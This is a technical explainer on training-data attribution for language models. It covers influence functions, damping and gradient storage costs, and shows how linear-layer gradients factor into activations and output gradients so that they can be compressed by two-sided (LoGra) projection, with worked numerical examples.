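# Compressing the per-example gradients of linear layers: two-sided projection and low-rank storage for training-data attribution

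## Why attribution needs millions of stored gradients

Training-data attribution is the study of which training examples made a machine-learning model behave as it does. An attribution method takes a trained model and one of its outputs, such as a language model's answer to a question, then scores every training example and ranks them. Researchers use these rankings to find mislabelled or poisoned data, to choose data for further training, and to work out whose text contributed to an answer and might deserve payment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses such scores to trace a model's loss of safe behaviour to particular training documents.

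The most direct way to measure a training example's influence on a model's output is to delete the example, retrain the model from scratch and see how the output changes. Leave-one-out retraining takes N further training runs for a training set of N examples, which is impractical for a large language model. Gradient-based methods instead estimate the effect of deleting an example using a single trained model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the best known of these methods, influence functions, into deep learning.

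### From a gradient to a score

A neural network computes its output from the input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The loss measures how badly the network does on one example. For a language model, it is the negative log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it, summed over the example. The per-example gradient is the vector of derivatives of that loss, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights a small step the other way. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient over a batch of examples, but attribution needs each example's gradient separately.

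Suppose a training example has gradient g and the query (the output under study) has gradient q. One training step on the example, with step size η, changes the weights by −ηg. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on the query by η times the dot product q·g. This dot product is the simplest attribution score, positive if learning the example helps with the query and negative if it hurts. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) derived the score this way in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* and summed it over several checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). On a small classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss at individual steps had a correlation of 0.978.

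Influence functions aim instead at the model that retraining would produce. Suppose that training has found the weights with the lowest average loss over N examples, and give one example a little extra weight ε in that average. The minimum shifts. Koh and Liang take from classical statistics the result that it shifts at the rate −H⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Deleting the example corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the loss on the query rises by about (1/N) qᵀH⁻¹g. Without the constant, the score is

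influence = qᵀ H⁻¹ g

or query gradient, inverse curvature, training gradient. If H is the identity matrix, this is the gradient dot product again.

The inverse curvature, H⁻¹, accounts for the rest of the training set. Where the loss curves steeply, the other examples constrain the weights, so adding or removing one example hardly moves them, but where the loss is nearly flat, a single example can move them a long way. Koh and Liang showed the effect of including H⁻¹ with a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared to help, although many of them did harm.

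*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) explains that two assumptions behind the formula fail for large networks. Many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so the loss can be flat in some directions, which leaves H without an inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, which can leave H with negative curvature. The usual fix is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping.

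Damping caps the multiplier for any direction at 1/λ. Suppose a model has two weights, q and g are both (1, 1), and the curvature is 10 along the first weight and 0.0001 along the second. The undamped influence is 1/10 + 1/0.0001 = 10,000.1, nearly all of it from the second weight, which the data barely constrain. With λ = 0.1, the influence falls to 1/10.1 + 1/0.1001, or about 10.1.

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives a form of the damped curvature matrix that recent large-scale systems use, GᵀG + λI, where the rows of G are the training gradients and I is the identity matrix. These systems can compute this matrix from the gradients, without second derivatives.

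Damping also changes what the score measures. According to Grosse and colleagues, the damped score approximates the effect of the model learning one more example while a penalty keeps its weights and outputs close to their trained values. This is a more local change than retraining from scratch. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores are still useful. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether influence scores identified those sentences. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant to the query, but they did not always contain the construction or fact.

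### One pass over the data, then many queries

For each query, a system can compute H⁻¹q once and then take its dot product with the gradient of every training example. Multiplying in this order requires only one solve with the curvature matrix H per query, but computing the training gradients still takes a pass over the whole training set. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this pass takes about as much compute as one epoch of training (one run through all the data), which often costs more than $1 million when pretraining a large language model.

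Training gradients do not depend on the query, so a system can compute them once and store them. *GRASS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into a cache stage and an attribute stage. In the cache stage, the system computes the gradient of each training example, builds the curvature matrix, multiplies each gradient by the inverse of that matrix and stores the results. In the attribute stage, it computes the gradient of a new query and takes its dot product with every stored vector. Because the curvature matrix is symmetric, the score is the same whether the inverse is applied to the training gradients or to the query gradient. The attribute stage is then a search for similar vectors, for which good database tools already exist.

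The obstacle is the size of the store. A gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one example's gradient in half precision (two bytes per number) takes 16 GB, as much as the model itself. A million examples would take 16 petabytes. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) worked with an 8-billion-parameter model and C4, a collection of web text with 365 million examples. The raw gradients would have filled nearly 6,000 petabytes.

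### Recomputing or shortening

An alternative is to store no training gradients and recompute them for each query. Grosse and colleagues did this for models of up to 52 billion parameters. They judged that saving the gradients to disk would not help, because reading them back takes longer than recomputing them.

They approximate the curvature with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so its exact curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries. The older K-FAC method replaces this matrix with the Kronecker product of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, which multiplies each entry of one by the whole of the other. One matrix holds the covariances of the layer's input activations, and the other holds the covariances of its output gradients, the derivatives of the loss with respect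 to the layer's outputs. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so K-FAC inverts only the two small matrices. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of this approximation but re-estimates the eigenvalues, one per weight, from gradients of whole sequences.

EK-FAC reduces the computation needed for the curvature, but attribution still requires a pass over the training data to compute gradients. Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory together and could share one pass. They also tried searching only documents that had words in common with the query, which risks missing more abstractly related ones. Each new batch of queries still needs another pass. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Choe and colleagues estimated that running 256 queries against a billion tokens would take 11,300 GPU-hours.

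The other way out is to shorten the gradients and store the short versions. Dense projection strings the gradient of all layers into one vector with n entries and multiplies it by a random matrix P with D rows and n columns. The result has D entries. The influence score keeps its form, with projected gradients and a curvature matrix of only D by D:

influence ≈ (Pq)ᵀ (PHPᵀ + λI)⁻¹ (Pg)

*TRAK* (2023) is the best-known method of this type. With D = 4,096, each example's gradient takes 8 KB in half precision instead of 16 GB, so the gradients for a million examples fit in 8 GB.

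The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma explains why a random matrix can preserve useful information. With high probability, a random projection to length D preserves the distances between N vectors to within a factor of 1 ± ε if D is at least some constant times (log N)/ε². This minimum does not depend on the original length n. Hu and colleagues caution that the lemma does not fully justify projection for influence scores, because these also involve an inverse curvature matrix that the system computes after projection. Choe and colleagues justify projection differently, arguing that damping already shrinks the contribution of directions with little curvature, and that a projection limits the number of directions more abruptly.

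At 8 billion parameters, dense projection fails because P is too large and multiplying by it is too slow. Each row of P is as long as the gradient and takes 32 GB at four bytes per entry, so 4,096 rows take about 128 TB. A large data-centre GPU of the type Choe and colleagues used has 80 GB of memory. For a reasonably large D, multiplying by P usually takes longer than computing the gradient.

Hu and colleagues point out that TRAK's official code avoids storing P by using a structured random transform, which also runs much faster. But the full gradient must still exist before the transform can shorten it, and that takes 16 GB for every example in the batch. Choe and colleagues ran out of GPU memory when they tried TRAK on models with more than a billion parameters.

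A smaller D would ease all of this but worsen the ranking. Chang and colleagues found that results for their 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at D = 65,536, where they stopped because the store had reached 87 TB. The structure of linear layers makes the approach practical, because it lets a system project two short vectors per token instead of one very large gradient. This reduces the projection matrices to about 1 GB for the same 8 billion parameters and 4,096 dimensions.

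### Testing a ranking

Any such shortcut can damage the scores, so the resulting rankings need to be tested. Leave-one-out retraining is an obvious test, and it works in simple cases. Koh and Liang removed training examples one at a time from a logistic regression on handwritten digits, and the changes in loss closely matched their predictions. In deep networks, the effect of one example is so small that random differences between training runs easily hide it. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that the agreement between predicted and actual outcomes fell sharply for every method when only one example was removed.

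The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well an attribution method predicts the effect of removing many training examples at once. The evaluator draws random subsets of the training data, often half its size, trains a new model on each, and records the model's output on the query. The attribution method predicts each output by summing its scores for the examples in the subset. LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and measured outputs. A value of 1 means the method ranked all the subsets correctly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

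Suppose four training examples A, B, C and D have scores of 5, 3, 1 and −2 for some query. The evaluator trains four models on two examples each and records the log-probability of the correct answer.

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured log-probability | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 1 | −1.1 | 2 |
| A, C | 6 | 2 | −0.7 | 1 |
| B, D | 1 | 3 | −2.0 | 3 |
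| C, D | −1 | 4 | −2.6 | 4 |

The rankings differ only on the first two subsets. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so Spearman's formula gives an LDS of 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. A real evaluation uses many more subsets and averages the result over many queries.

LDS adds up individual scores, so it is a poor measure of joint effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) examines this limit. If two training texts are near copies, deleting either one may change nothing while deleting both changes a lot, and a pair of separate scores can't represent that. LDS also takes a lot of compute. Choe and colleagues needed up to 1,800 retraining runs for their accuracy tests, so they ran those tests only on small models, the largest of which was a GPT-2.

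Chang and colleagues introduced the tail-patch score for a model too large to retrain even once. They start from the finished model, take one extra training step on a single highly ranked example and measure how much the probability of the query's target text rises. The score is this rise averaged over each query's ten top-ranked examples and over all queries. Across all of C4, the gradient dot product scored 0.04%, because long, irrelevant documents with large gradients often ranked near the top. Scaling all gradients to the same length raised the score to 1.95%, and adding a curvature correction raised it to 2.11%.

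A tail-patch step measures an example's effect on a finished model, which may differ from its effect early in training. A high score also doesn't mean that the top-ranked texts contain the answer. BM25, a keyword search that ignores the model, was better than any of the gradient methods at finding passages that state the fact, yet its tail-patch score was 0.83%. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some published benchmarks and loses to them on others. These results probably conflict in part because some benchmarks look for texts that state the fact, while others look for texts that influenced the model.

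## Capturing a linear layer's gradient as activations and output gradients

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies an input vector a by a weight matrix W to give an output vector z = Wa. Each row of W corresponds to one entry of z, and each column to one entry of a.

Start with a single token. The weight in row i and column j, Wᵢⱼ, affects only output zᵢ, and a small change in the weight changes zᵢ by aⱼ times as much. Let δ be the output gradient, so that δᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to zᵢ. By the chain rule,

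∂loss/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ aⱼ

Together, these products form the matrix δaᵀ, the outer product of δ and a. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the 8,192 numbers in δ and a therefore determine all 16.8 million entries of a one-token gradient.

A text of T tokens passes through the same W once per token, and the contributions add up. The weight gradient of the whole example, its summed gradient matrix, is

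∇W = Σₜ δₜaₜᵀ

where t runs over the tokens. The output gradient δₜ is the derivative of the whole example's loss, because the predictions at later tokens also depend on token t. If the layer adds a bias to its output, the formula still holds: Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, treats the bias as one more column of W whose input is always 1.

Attribution scores treat a gradient as a vector, so the matrix has to be flattened. Vectorization, written vec, stacks the columns of a matrix on top of one another. For two vectors, the Kronecker product a ⊗ δ is δ times each entry of a in turn, joined end to end. This gives the same numbers as flattening δaᵀ, so

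vec(∇W) = Σₜ aₜ ⊗ δₜ

The Kronecker form is useful because (A ⊗ B)(a ⊗ δ) = (Aa) ⊗ (Bδ), so a matrix with Kronecker structure acts on the activations and output gradients separately. A system can therefore apply the inverse of the K-FAC curvature matrix without building the gradient.

### A layer small enough to work by hand

Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs, and a training text of two tokens. The input activations are a₁ = (1, 0, 2) and a₂ = (0, 1, 1), and the output gradients are δ₁ = (1, −1) and δ₂ = (2, 1).

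| | Token 1: δ₁a₁ᵀ | Token 2: δ₂a₂ᵀ | Sum: ∇W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Output 2 | −1, 0, −2 | 0, 1, 1 | −1, 1, −1 |

Stacking the columns of the sum gives (1, −1, 2, 1, 4, −1). The Kronecker products are a₁ ⊗ δ₁ = (1, −1, 0, 0, 2, −2) and a₂ ⊗ δ₂ = (0, 0, 2, 1, 2, 1), which add up to the same vector.

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that sum to it, so the rank of ∇W is at most T. It also can't exceed the number of inputs or outputs. Here the limit is 2, and ∇W has rank 2. In a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, a text of 128 tokens gives a gradient of rank 128 at most. The token factors (the pairs aₜ and δₜ) take up less space than the matrix only if the text is short enough. In this tiny layer, they take ten numbers and the matrix takes six.

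### Comparing two gradients without building either

The dot product of two one-token gradients splits in two. Multiplying δaᵀ and δ′a′ᵀ entry by entry and adding everything up gives (a·a′)(δ·δ′), the dot product of the activations times the dot product of the output gradients. For longer texts, every token of one meets every token of the other:

⟨∇W, ∇W′⟩ = Σₜ Σₛ (aₜ·a′ₛ)(δₜ·δ′ₛ)

The left side is the sum of the entrywise products of the two matrices, which equals the dot product of the flattened gradients. The right side is exact. Adding the results for all layers gives the gradient dot product for those layers' weights.

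Suppose a query, also of two tokens, has activations a′₁ = (2, 1, 0) and a′₂ = (1, 0, 1) and output gradients δ′₁ = (1, 3) and δ′₂ = (0, 1). Its summed gradient matrix has rows (2, 1, 0) and (7, 3, 1). Multiplied entry by entry with the training gradient, it gives 2 + 2 + 0 − 7 + 3 − 1 = −1. The token factors give the same answer:

| Training token | Query token | a·a′ | δ·δ′ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
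| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table also separates the contributions of individual training tokens, which the summed matrices combine. The first token contributes −7 and the second +6, so two strong effects nearly cancel and leave a score near zero. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for attribution, uses this breakdown to score individual training tokens. In one query, Pythia-410M, a small language model, had to complete a sentence about a stingray that feeds on "caridean" with the word "shrimp". Under the plain dot product, the highest-scoring positions in a relevant training passage included a fragment of "hunts" and the word "of". With a K-FAC or EK-FAC correction, the scores concentrated on "of caridean", the phrase just before "shrimp".

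The identity was in use before it was applied to attribution. Goodfellow's 2015 report used the one-vector case to find the norm of every example's gradient in a batch from a single backward pass (the computation that works out derivatives from the last layer back to the first). This works because the squared norm of δaᵀ is the squared norm of δ times the squared norm of a. The purpose was to sample examples with large gradients more often during training.

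Privacy researchers then used it. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can change a model by capping the norm of each per-example gradient and adding random noise. This requires the norm of every example's gradient but not the gradient itself. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) reduced memory use by building per-example gradients for only one layer at a time. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) avoided building per-example gradients at all. Their "ghost clipping" computes the norm of a text's gradient by using the double sum above to compare the text with itself. In the worked example this gives 10 + 2 + 2 + 10 = 24, which matches the sum of the squared entries of ∇W. Adding only the two tokens' own squared norms would give 20. With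 ghost clipping they could train GPT-2-large on a GPU with 24 GB of memory, where two standard implementations could not fit a single example.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, brought the method to attribution by comparing a training example with a validation example instead of with itself. They put both in the same batch, so one backward pass produces all the factors. When they trained a small GPT-2, scoring every batch this way barely slowed training and was more than 30 times faster than building each gradient. But the validation examples have to be available before training starts, so queries that arrive later need either saved checkpoints or a store of training gradients.

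### Recording the factors with hooks

Ordinary training already computes both sets of vectors. The forward pass produces each layer's input activations, and the backward pass produces its output gradients. Capturing them only requires copying them during these passes.

PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, provides hooks for this, which are functions attached to a layer that run at fixed points in the computation. Liu and colleagues attach a forward hook to each selected layer to record its input, and a backward hook to record the gradient with respect to its output. For a batch of B texts of T tokens, each hook receives B × T vectors, and the system pairs them by text and token. It can then multiply, project or save the pairs and free the memory before the backward pass reaches the next layer. Choe and colleagues also use hooks, because they work alongside PyTorch's tools for spreading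 a model over several GPUs.

As Wang and colleagues point out, one text's loss does not depend on another text's outputs, so the derivative of the summed batch loss with respect to a text's output is that text's own output gradient. Many training programs average the loss instead, which divides every output gradient by the averaging factor. If that factor is the number of tokens in the batch, it changes from one batch to the next. The system must undo this scaling before it can compare scores from different batches.

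A backward pass normally does two matrix multiplications in each linear layer. One computes the gradient with respect to the layer's input, Wᵀδ, which the layers below need. The other computes the weight gradient, summed over the batch, which the optimizer uses to update the weights. Attribution on a finished model makes no updates, so the summed weight gradient is unused. Liu and colleagues offer a capture mode that skips computing it. On Pythia-410M, standard capture took 7–19% longer than this mode and used up to 4.5 GB more peak memory. The difference was largest for the plain dot product with projected gradients, which adds little other work.

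Freezing the weights has the same effect, because PyTorch then doesn't compute gradients for them. The library described in *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) freezes the weights. Neither approach works during training, when the optimizer needs the weight gradients.

### Which layers fit the form

Several other layers can be treated as linear layers. A convolution, common in image models, slides small filters across an image and applies the same weights at every position. Unfolding copies the patch of image under the filters at each position into a vector, which then serves as a token. A layer with 3 by 3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels becomes a linear layer with 576 inputs and 128 outputs. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) extended per-example gradients to convolutional layers, and *Scalable and Efficient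 Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) extended ghost clipping to them.

An embedding layer, which looks up a vector for each token, also fits this form. The lookup is equivalent to multiplying the embedding matrix by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of two one-hot vectors is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. Two texts can therefore influence each other in this layer only through tokens they share, so its part of the score is a kind of weighted word match. In their large speed tests, Liu and colleagues captured only the linear layers inside the transformer blocks, leaving out the embeddings and the output layer.

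Normalization layers are the exception. They rescale each feature of a vector to a standard range, then multiply it by its own learned weight. Each weight connects one input to one output, so the gradient contains only the diagonal of the outer product, which is the entrywise product of the normalized input x and the output gradient, summed over tokens.

Two-sided projection multiplies the input activations and the output gradients by separate small matrices, which mixes the features on each side before the two sides are multiplied together. This doesn't work for a normalization layer, whose gradient multiplies each feature's input only by that same feature's output gradient. Suppose x = (1, 2) and δ = (3, 4), so the gradient is (3, 8). Projecting this gradient by adding up its entries gives 11, but adding up the entries of x and δ first gives 3 × 7 = 21. The extra 10 comes from the products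 1 × 4 and 2 × 3, which pair one feature's input with another's output gradient and are not the derivative of any weight in the layer. Liu and colleagues therefore compute a normalization layer's gradient before projecting it, which is practical because the layer has only one weight per feature. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) uses the same small size to track how much gradients vary between examples during training.

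### Shared weights and repeated forward passes

The capture scheme assumes that each layer runs once per example and has its own weights. Two common practices break this assumption, and neither necessarily raises an error.

The first is weight tying. GPT-2 and many other language models use one matrix both to embed the input tokens and to score candidates for the next token. The gradient of that matrix is the sum of two parts, ∇W_in + ∇W_out, one from each use. A dot product between two such sums has four terms, but a system that treats the two uses as separate layers misses the two terms that compare one text's input part with the other's output part.

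El Mais, Chehab and colleagues (2026), in *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings*, describe the same error in ghost clipping, where it gives the wrong norm. They write that they know of no way to compute the missing term without building the gradients, and recommend giving the model two separate matrices. But Ding, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Differentially Private Transformer*, had already shown that the term needs only the rows of ∇W_out for tokens in the text, because the input side is one-hot. The double sum over tokens avoids building even those rows. For each pair of positions s and t, it takes the dot product of the embedding gradient at s with the output layer's input at t, and multiplies it by the output gradient at t for the token at s. Separating the matrices is an option for a model that has not been trained yet, but for attribution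 on an existing model it would change the weights whose influence is in question.

The second practice is gradient checkpointing, also called activation checkpointing. To save memory, PyTorch can discard the activations in part of a model after the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them, so the layers in that part run forward twice. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a forward hook runs every time a layer computes an output, so a simple hook stores two copies of the activations for one set of output gradients. If the program then matches stored activations to output gradients in order, it can pair an output gradient with activations from the wrong batch.

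The dattri-LLM library guards against both problems. It records repeated uses of a layer separately, and it detects a recomputed forward pass by checking whether a backward pass is already under way. A builder can test any capture code by running one example with ordinary weight gradients switched on, then multiplying and summing the captured factors. The result should match the gradient that PyTorch stored for the same matrix, up to rounding error. With a tied matrix, they match only if the code has added both parts of the gradient.

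## Projecting the two sides separately

A linear layer's gradient is a sum of outer products, so a system can project the two vectors in each product to fewer dimensions before multiplying them, without forming the full gradient. Choe and colleagues, who presented this method at NeurIPS in 2025, call it LoGra (low-rank gradient projection).

Each layer gets two small matrices. P_in has k_in rows and one column for each input of the layer, and P_out has k_out rows and one column for each output. The system handles a training text in four steps:

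1. During the forward pass, it multiplies each token's input activations by P_in, which leaves k_in numbers.
2. During the backward pass, it multiplies each token's output gradient by P_out, which leaves k_out numbers.
3. It takes the outer product of the two short vectors.
4. It adds up these outer products over all the tokens.

The result is a matrix with k_out rows and k_in columns:

G̃ = Σₜ (P_out δₜ)(P_in aₜ)ᵀ

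Flattened, this is a vector of D = k_in × k_out numbers, and the system stores one such vector per example and layer.

Pruthi and colleagues described the two-sided projection in an appendix in 2020, before it had its current name, for a layer that processes one input vector per example. They noted that a system could also keep the two short vectors separate instead of multiplying them, but that this does not suit fast nearest-neighbour search. Choe and colleagues later added the sum over tokens and used the method on language models with billions of parameters.

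### Why the result is a projection of the full gradient

P_in and P_out are the same for every token, so both can move outside the sum:

G̃ = P_out (Σₜ δₜaₜᵀ) P_inᵀ = P_out ∇W P_inᵀ

Projecting the tokens first therefore gives exactly the same matrix as building the whole gradient and multiplying it on both sides.

Dense projection multiplies the flattened gradient by a single matrix, and the two-sided version also has this form:

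vec(G̃) = (P_in ⊗ P_out) vec(∇W)

We can prove this by writing out the entry of G̃ in row q and column p, which is the sum, over all i and j, of P_out[q,i] × ∇Wᵢⱼ × P_in[p,j]. Each gradient entry ∇Wᵢⱼ therefore has the weight P_in[p,j] × P_out[q,i]. These products are the entries of the Kronecker product P_in ⊗ P_out, and stacking the columns of G̃ and ∇W puts their entries in the matching order. Choe and colleagues reach the same result token by token, from the rule that (P_in ⊗ P_out)(a ⊗ δ) = (P_in a) ⊗ (P_out δ). *ATHENA* (2026), which applies LoGra to selecting training data for robots, does the same with time steps in place of tokens.

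We can check this on the layer from the previous section, which has three inputs and two outputs. Its training text had activations (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) and output gradients (1, −1) and (2, 1). Let P_in have the rows (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), and let P_out have the single row (1, −1).

| | P_in a | P_out δ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (3, −1) | 2 | (6, −2) |
| Token 2 | (2, −2) | 1 | (2, −2) |
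| Sum | | | (8, −4) |

The Kronecker product P_in ⊗ P_out has rows (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1). Multiplying it by the flattened gradient, (1, −1, 2, 1, 4, −1), also gives (8, −4).

The query from that example projects to (−8, −2). P_in has two rows of plus and minus ones and P_out has one, so we divide the dot product of the projections by 2 to correct its scale, which gives (−64 + 8)/2 = −28. The exact gradient dot product was −1. Two numbers are far too few for a good estimate, but the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible matrices of plus and minus ones is exactly −1.

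Pruthi and colleagues point out that the projected dot product equals the full gradient dot product on average whenever P_in and P_out are independent and each is scaled so that PᵀP averages to the identity matrix. For one training token and one query token, the projected dot product factors into (P_in a · P_in a′)(P_out δ · P_out δ′). Because the two matrices are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages, (a·a′)(δ·δ′). Summing over all pairs of tokens gives the full gradient dot product. Choe and colleagues also tried matrices built from principal components instead of random numbers.

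### Counting the work for one layer

Dense projection of a gradient with n entries to D values takes nD multiplications. Two-sided projection takes k_in × n_in + k_out × n_out per token, where n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. In a square layer, where n_in and n_out both equal √n, setting k_in and k_out to √D makes this 2√(nD), plus D multiplications for the outer product. The number of multiplications therefore falls from order nD to order √(nD). Choe and colleagues give these figures per example, leaving out the number of tokens. For a text of T tokens, two-sided projection takes T times the per-token number of multiplications.

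Suppose we project the gradient of a 512-token text for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, keeping 64 dimensions on each side. Each side shrinks by a factor f of 64, so the gradient shrinks by a factor of f² = 4,096, from 16.8 million entries to 4,096.

| | Dense projection | Two-sided projection |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the projection matrices | 68.7 billion | 524,288 |
| Multiplications to build the full gradient | 8.6 billion | none |
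| Multiplications to project | 68.7 billion | 268 million |
| Multiplications for the short outer products | none | 2.1 million |
| Values kept per example | 4,096 | 4,096 |

In total, the two-sided route takes about 286 times fewer multiplications than the dense route. The ratio is about 130,000 for a single token and falls towards 32 for very long texts, where building the full gradient accounts for most of the dense route's multiplications. Two-sided projection also adds little to the model's own computation. For each token, the layer needs 16.8 million multiplications in the forward pass and the same number to pass gradients back to the layers below. The projection adds 528,384, or 1.6%.

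Choe and colleagues give a figure of 1 GB for a whole model's projection matrices, and a count for Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, is close to that. The model has 32 blocks with seven linear layers each, and the input and output dimensions of these 224 layers add up to about 2.6 million. If each projection matrix has 64 rows, the matrices hold 168 million numbers in total, or 0.7 GB at four bytes each.

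The 4,096 dimensions in this count are per layer. If a system captures all 224 layers, each example takes up 917,504 values, or 1.8 MB in half precision rather than 8 KB. The comparison with the 128 TB for dense projection is still fair. Giving each layer its own dense projection to 4,096 values only divides the columns of the full projection matrix among the layers, so the total size stays the same.

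### An added branch that leaves the model unchanged

Choe and colleagues implement the projection by adding three small linear layers beside each original one. An encoder holds P_in and shortens the input. A bottleneck holds a k_out by k_in matrix M, which starts at zero. A decoder holds P_outᵀ and expands the result to the layer's output size. The layer now computes

z = Wa + P_outᵀ M P_in a

Since M is zero, the branch adds nothing to z, so the model's outputs don't change. The backward pass is also unaffected, because the branch adds P_inᵀ Mᵀ P_out δ to the gradient that flows to the layers below, and this term is zero too.

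The gradient of M itself is generally not zero. For any linear layer, the weight gradient is the output gradient times the input, whatever values the weights have. The bottleneck's input is P_in a. To find its output gradient, the backward pass multiplies δ by the transpose of the decoder's matrix, which gives P_out δ. Adding up over tokens, the gradient of M is

Σₜ (P_out δₜ)(P_in aₜ)ᵀ

which is the projected gradient G̃. A programmer only has to ask for the per-example gradients of M, which has 4,096 weights at 64 dimensions a side.

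The bottleneck has to be the matrix that is set to zero. A zero encoder or decoder would also leave the model's outputs unchanged, but every projected gradient would then be zero, because the bottleneck would have a zero input or a zero output gradient.

In the small example, M is a single row of two numbers, and its gradient is (8, −4). Raising the first number from 0 to 0.001 has the same effect as adding 0.001 to the first row of W and subtracting 0.001 from the second. To a first approximation, the loss rises by 0.001 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 1 − 1 + 1) = 0.008, which is 0.001 times the gradient's first entry. Each stored value is therefore the slope of the loss along one direction in the layer's weight space.

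The added layers unnecessarily multiply zeros by the decoder in the forward pass and by the encoder's transpose in the backward pass, which roughly doubles the multiplications to 1.06 million per token in the layer above. Liu and colleagues avoid this by projecting the vectors their hooks already captured. Their method gives the same numbers without adding layers to the model.

### How the branch differs from LoRA

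The branch resembles LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way of fine-tuning large models cheaply. The software that Choe and colleagues released even uses the name add_lora for the function that attaches it. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes

z = Wa + U R a

R reduces the input to r numbers, and U expands them to the output size. Usually R starts with random values and U starts at zero. Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour mostly through U. *IPA*, a proposal for improving LoRA, reports that earlier analyses found R changes little during training. LoGra keeps all the matrices fixed and computes the gradient of M only for attribution.

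Without the extra matrix in the middle, an adapter whose U is zero gives only a one-sided projection. The gradient of R is zero, and the gradient of U is ∇W Rᵀ, which shortens the input side but keeps the full output size. In the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, an adapter with r = 16 would have a gradient of 65,536 nonzero values, 16 times as many as a LoGra bottleneck with 64 dimensions a side. *On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters* (2025) uses this correspondence between projected gradients and adapters to reduce training memory.

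Some attribution methods, such as LESS and DataInf, use LoRA gradients, but Choe and colleagues point out that these methods apply only to fine-tuning. An adapter's gradient describes how a text would change the adapter's weights, which only fine-tuning texts did, because pretraining changed W before the adapter existed. LoGra compresses the gradient of W, so it can compare texts from either stage.

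Quirke and colleagues recommend that people who control the fine-tuning train a LoRA adapter and attribute its behaviour, because its gradients have orders of magnitude fewer entries than those of the whole model. They suggest adjusting r to control the resources this takes. The scores then apply to the LoRA-tuned model, which may differ from one fully fine-tuned on the same data.

### Two meanings of "Kronecker-factored"

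LoGra and K-FAC both use a Kronecker product of two matrices, one for each side of the layer. LoGra uses P_in ⊗ P_out to shorten gradients, while K-FAC uses A ⊗ S, the product of the activation and output-gradient covariances, to approximate the curvature matrix and leaves the gradients at full length.

EK-FAC also uses a Kronecker product, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) writes out. The method multiplies a gradient by the eigenvectors of A on one side and those of S on the other. These eigenvector matrices are square, so they only express the gradient in new coordinates, with as many entries as before. Keeping only the leading eigenvectors on each side would make this a two-sided projection, and Choe and colleagues build their principal-component matrices this way.

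The choice of projection is independent of the choice of curvature approximation. Quirke and colleagues' library has separate settings for the two. Grosse and colleagues combined factored curvature with unprojected training gradients. Choe and colleagues instead projected with two factors, then computed an ordinary curvature matrix from the projected gradients. They argue that avoiding K-FAC's approximation helps accuracy.

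The two can also go together. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) applies the two-sided projection to K-FAC's curvature matrix:

(P_in ⊗ P_out)(A ⊗ S)(P_in ⊗ P_out)ᵀ = (P_in A P_inᵀ) ⊗ (P_out S P_outᵀ)

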